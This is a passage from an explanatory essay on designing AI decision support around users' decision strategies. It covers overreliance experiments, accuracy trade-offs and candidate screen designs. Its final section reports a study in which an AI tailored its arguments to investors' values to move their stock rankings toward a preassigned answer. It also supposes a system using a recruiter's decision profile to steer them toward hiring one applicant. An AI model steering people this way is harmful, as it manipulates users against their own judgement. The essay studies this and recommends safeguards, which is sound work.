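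But the totals for the third experiment do not show the same trade-off. With delayed advice, people rejected correct advice in fewer decisions overall, because they had usually reached the right answer themselves and never saw the prediction. They also agreed with more of the AI's wrong predictions (28 versus 21), mostly because they had made the same mistakes on their own. Seeing no prediction may have confirmed those mistakes, since participants knew that one would appear only if the AI disagreed with them. Showing some contrary evidence even when the person and the AI agree might help, but the experiment did not test this.

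Only 7.5% of the predictions were wrong, so the results for wrong advice are based on few cases. The researchers also did not measure decision strategies, and an average over all participants cannot show whether some would do better with another design.

### Candidate designs for each strategy

The strategies suggest different ways to protect people from wrong advice. Researchers have tested some of the designs below, but not on groups classified by strategy and using automated advice:

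| User's strategy | Candidate design | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything but gives the AI too much weight | Contrary evidence shown first | Gives the other evidence more influence | Untested for this group |
| Decides on the AI's recommendation alone | First judgement before the advice | Brings in at least one other cue | Tested on mixed groups |
| Satisfices from the top of a ranking | Unranked or shuffled list | Stops the AI from deciding what the person sees first | Untested for this group |
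| Eliminates options by cutoffs | Alert when a cutoff removes a strong option | Makes the person notice a possible trade-off | Untested |
| Weighs attributes across several options | Side-by-side table | Makes the evidence easier to compare | Tested without AI advice |

Some of these designs could do more harm than good. In the earlier example, the aid is right 90% of the time and the user has three cues of their own, each right 70% of the time. If the screen shows any contrary cue before the recommendation, and the user decides on the first thing they see, they will reject 97% of wrong advice but also 66% of right advice, because at least one cue usually disagrees with the aid. They will be right only 41% of the time, compared with 90% if they had followed the aid.

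The same screen might help someone who weighs all the evidence but gives the aid so much weight that they never override it. If seeing the contrary evidence first led them to weigh it correctly, their accuracy would rise from 90% to 91%. This is a crossover in theory, but the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. Showing the contrary evidence first would be worth the risk only if the designer were about 98% certain that the user was a weigher.

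An unranked list has a similar problem. The recruiter who accepted anyone with at least 3 on every attribute would accept Clara or Ben, whichever came first. If the files were shuffled, the recruiter would choose Ben, the right choice, half the time. If the AI ranks Ben above Clara in 90% of such cases, the recruiter will choose correctly 90% of the time with the ranked list. Shuffling helps only if the ranking is right less than half the time.

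A better design for this recruiter might keep the ranking but require them to find a second acceptable applicant before deciding. The recruiter would then compare Clara with Ben and could notice Ben's higher total. This takes more reading. It also changes the recruiter's strategy instead of fitting it, because it works by getting a satisficer to weigh two options.

### Wrong labels and changing strategies

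Fitting decision support to a user's strategy also requires a reliable way to identify that strategy. Choices and click logs don't always provide one, and questionnaires may be worse. In the version of Zakay's questionnaire that Pande reprints, the scoring key reverses three of the four statements about calculating each option's utility, so agreeing with those three lowers a person's compensatory score, even though calculating utilities is part of weighing the evidence. Unless this is a printing error, some people who weigh everything will get scores that are too low.

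Even an accurate label for a user's strategy can go out of date. Doubling the number of attributes made more of Pachur's participants use take-the-best, and a recruiter may weigh all the evidence for a shortlist of three but use cutoffs to narrow a pool of fifty. The support itself can also change people's strategies. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reports exploratory evidence that people learn different ways of using AI assistance depending on the assistance they saw earlier. A system that classifies someone only once could keep fitting its support to a strategy the person no longer uses.

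Decision support can also adapt to what the person is doing now. Swaroop and colleagues base the assistance on how often a person over-relies, which measures the problem more directly than a general style does. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes responding to the user's current trust, for example by giving reasons why the advice may be wrong when trust is too high. In its studies of laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, trust correlated strongly with reliance. Neither approach requires a theory of how the person combines evidence, and the system can update both measures during the work. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) also considers adapting the help to the time available, since a design that makes people think first may take too long when they are in a hurry.

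Designers could also let people choose their own support, although people's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them. In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, those who trusted the AI more or were keener to use the system did worse when the AI was wrong. Acceptability still matters, because people may abandon a demanding tool in everyday work, as an expert told Communications of the ACM, though professionals making high-stakes decisions may put up with more friction.

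### Supporting a habit or changing it

A system that fits a person's style may make the style harder to change. Suppose a recruiter always decides by the work sample score, so the system shows only that score. The recruiter will decide faster and, with less to ignore, may make fewer mistakes in applying the rule. But they would choose Anna every time without seeing her score of 2 for experience, and would never find out that Ben was better.

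Correcting the habit would mean showing the scores that the recruiter usually ignores. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the job. If the work sample predicts performance much better than everything else, relying on it is sensible, and the extra scores may mislead the recruiter. If several attributes matter about equally, a side-by-side table could teach the recruiter that strengths can offset weaknesses. When a non-compensatory rule suits the task, Pande suggests training people to ignore irrelevant information, but did not test such training.

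Helping people decide well now can also conflict with helping them learn. Buçinca and colleagues trained one version of their 2024 program to maximise accuracy and another to improve people's skill. People learned significantly more with the learning version than with the accuracy version only if they were low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. The learning version also produced lower accuracy during the task. Good decisions made with the AI do not prove that people have learned anything, so a designer who wants to correct a habit has to test them later without it.

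### Personal profiles and persuasion

A system can also use information about how someone makes decisions to influence them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied two ways of personalising advice in an experiment with 240 people who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

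For half the participants, the AI matched its communication style to their personality by varying its tone, the length of its replies and how much it hedged. For half the participants, selected independently of the first split, it tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their job, income and household. It used the same evidence about the companies in every version.

| | Without it | With it |
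|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking: matched communication style | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Changed their ranking: tailored arguments | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The effect of matching communication style was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Tailored arguments had a clear effect and also moved people's rankings closer to the AI's. People who received them did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, or its advice as more correct. The tailoring had an effect even though they noticed it, and they reported being more influenced.

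The comparison does not rule out an effect of tone, because participants noticed the tailored arguments far more easily than the matched style, which may have been too subtle. Participants were also not investing real money, and the tailored arguments had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each stock, so the arguments may have influenced only the ranking.

In this experiment, "style" meant personality, which is a poor guide to whether a person weighs all the evidence or decides on one cue. It therefore does not test fitting in the sense discussed here. All three stocks were reasonable investments, so no ranking was wrong, and participants who changed their minds were not over-relying on the advice. The results show that personal information can make advice more influential, which would be useful if the advice was right and harmful if it was wrong.

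A profile of someone's decision strategy could be used in the same way. To get Clara hired, a system could show her first to a recruiter who satisfices. Because she has the best references, it could persuade a recruiter who decides on one cue that references matter most, and exaggerate their importance to a recruiter who weighs everything. It could do all of this without misstating her scores. Researchers have not tested this kind of persuasion, but the strategies imply that it would work.

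Rahman and colleagues recommend that systems reveal which outcome their advice favours, whose interests that outcome serves and how personal information changed the argument. They also suggest letting users remove that information and compare the personalised advice with an unpersonalised version. With a system fitted to decision strategy, the recruiter could switch to the standard display and see whether the recommendation still looked convincing. An employer could check for steering by measuring whether fitted support makes recruiters accept more right advice and less wrong advice, or more advice regardless of whether it is right.
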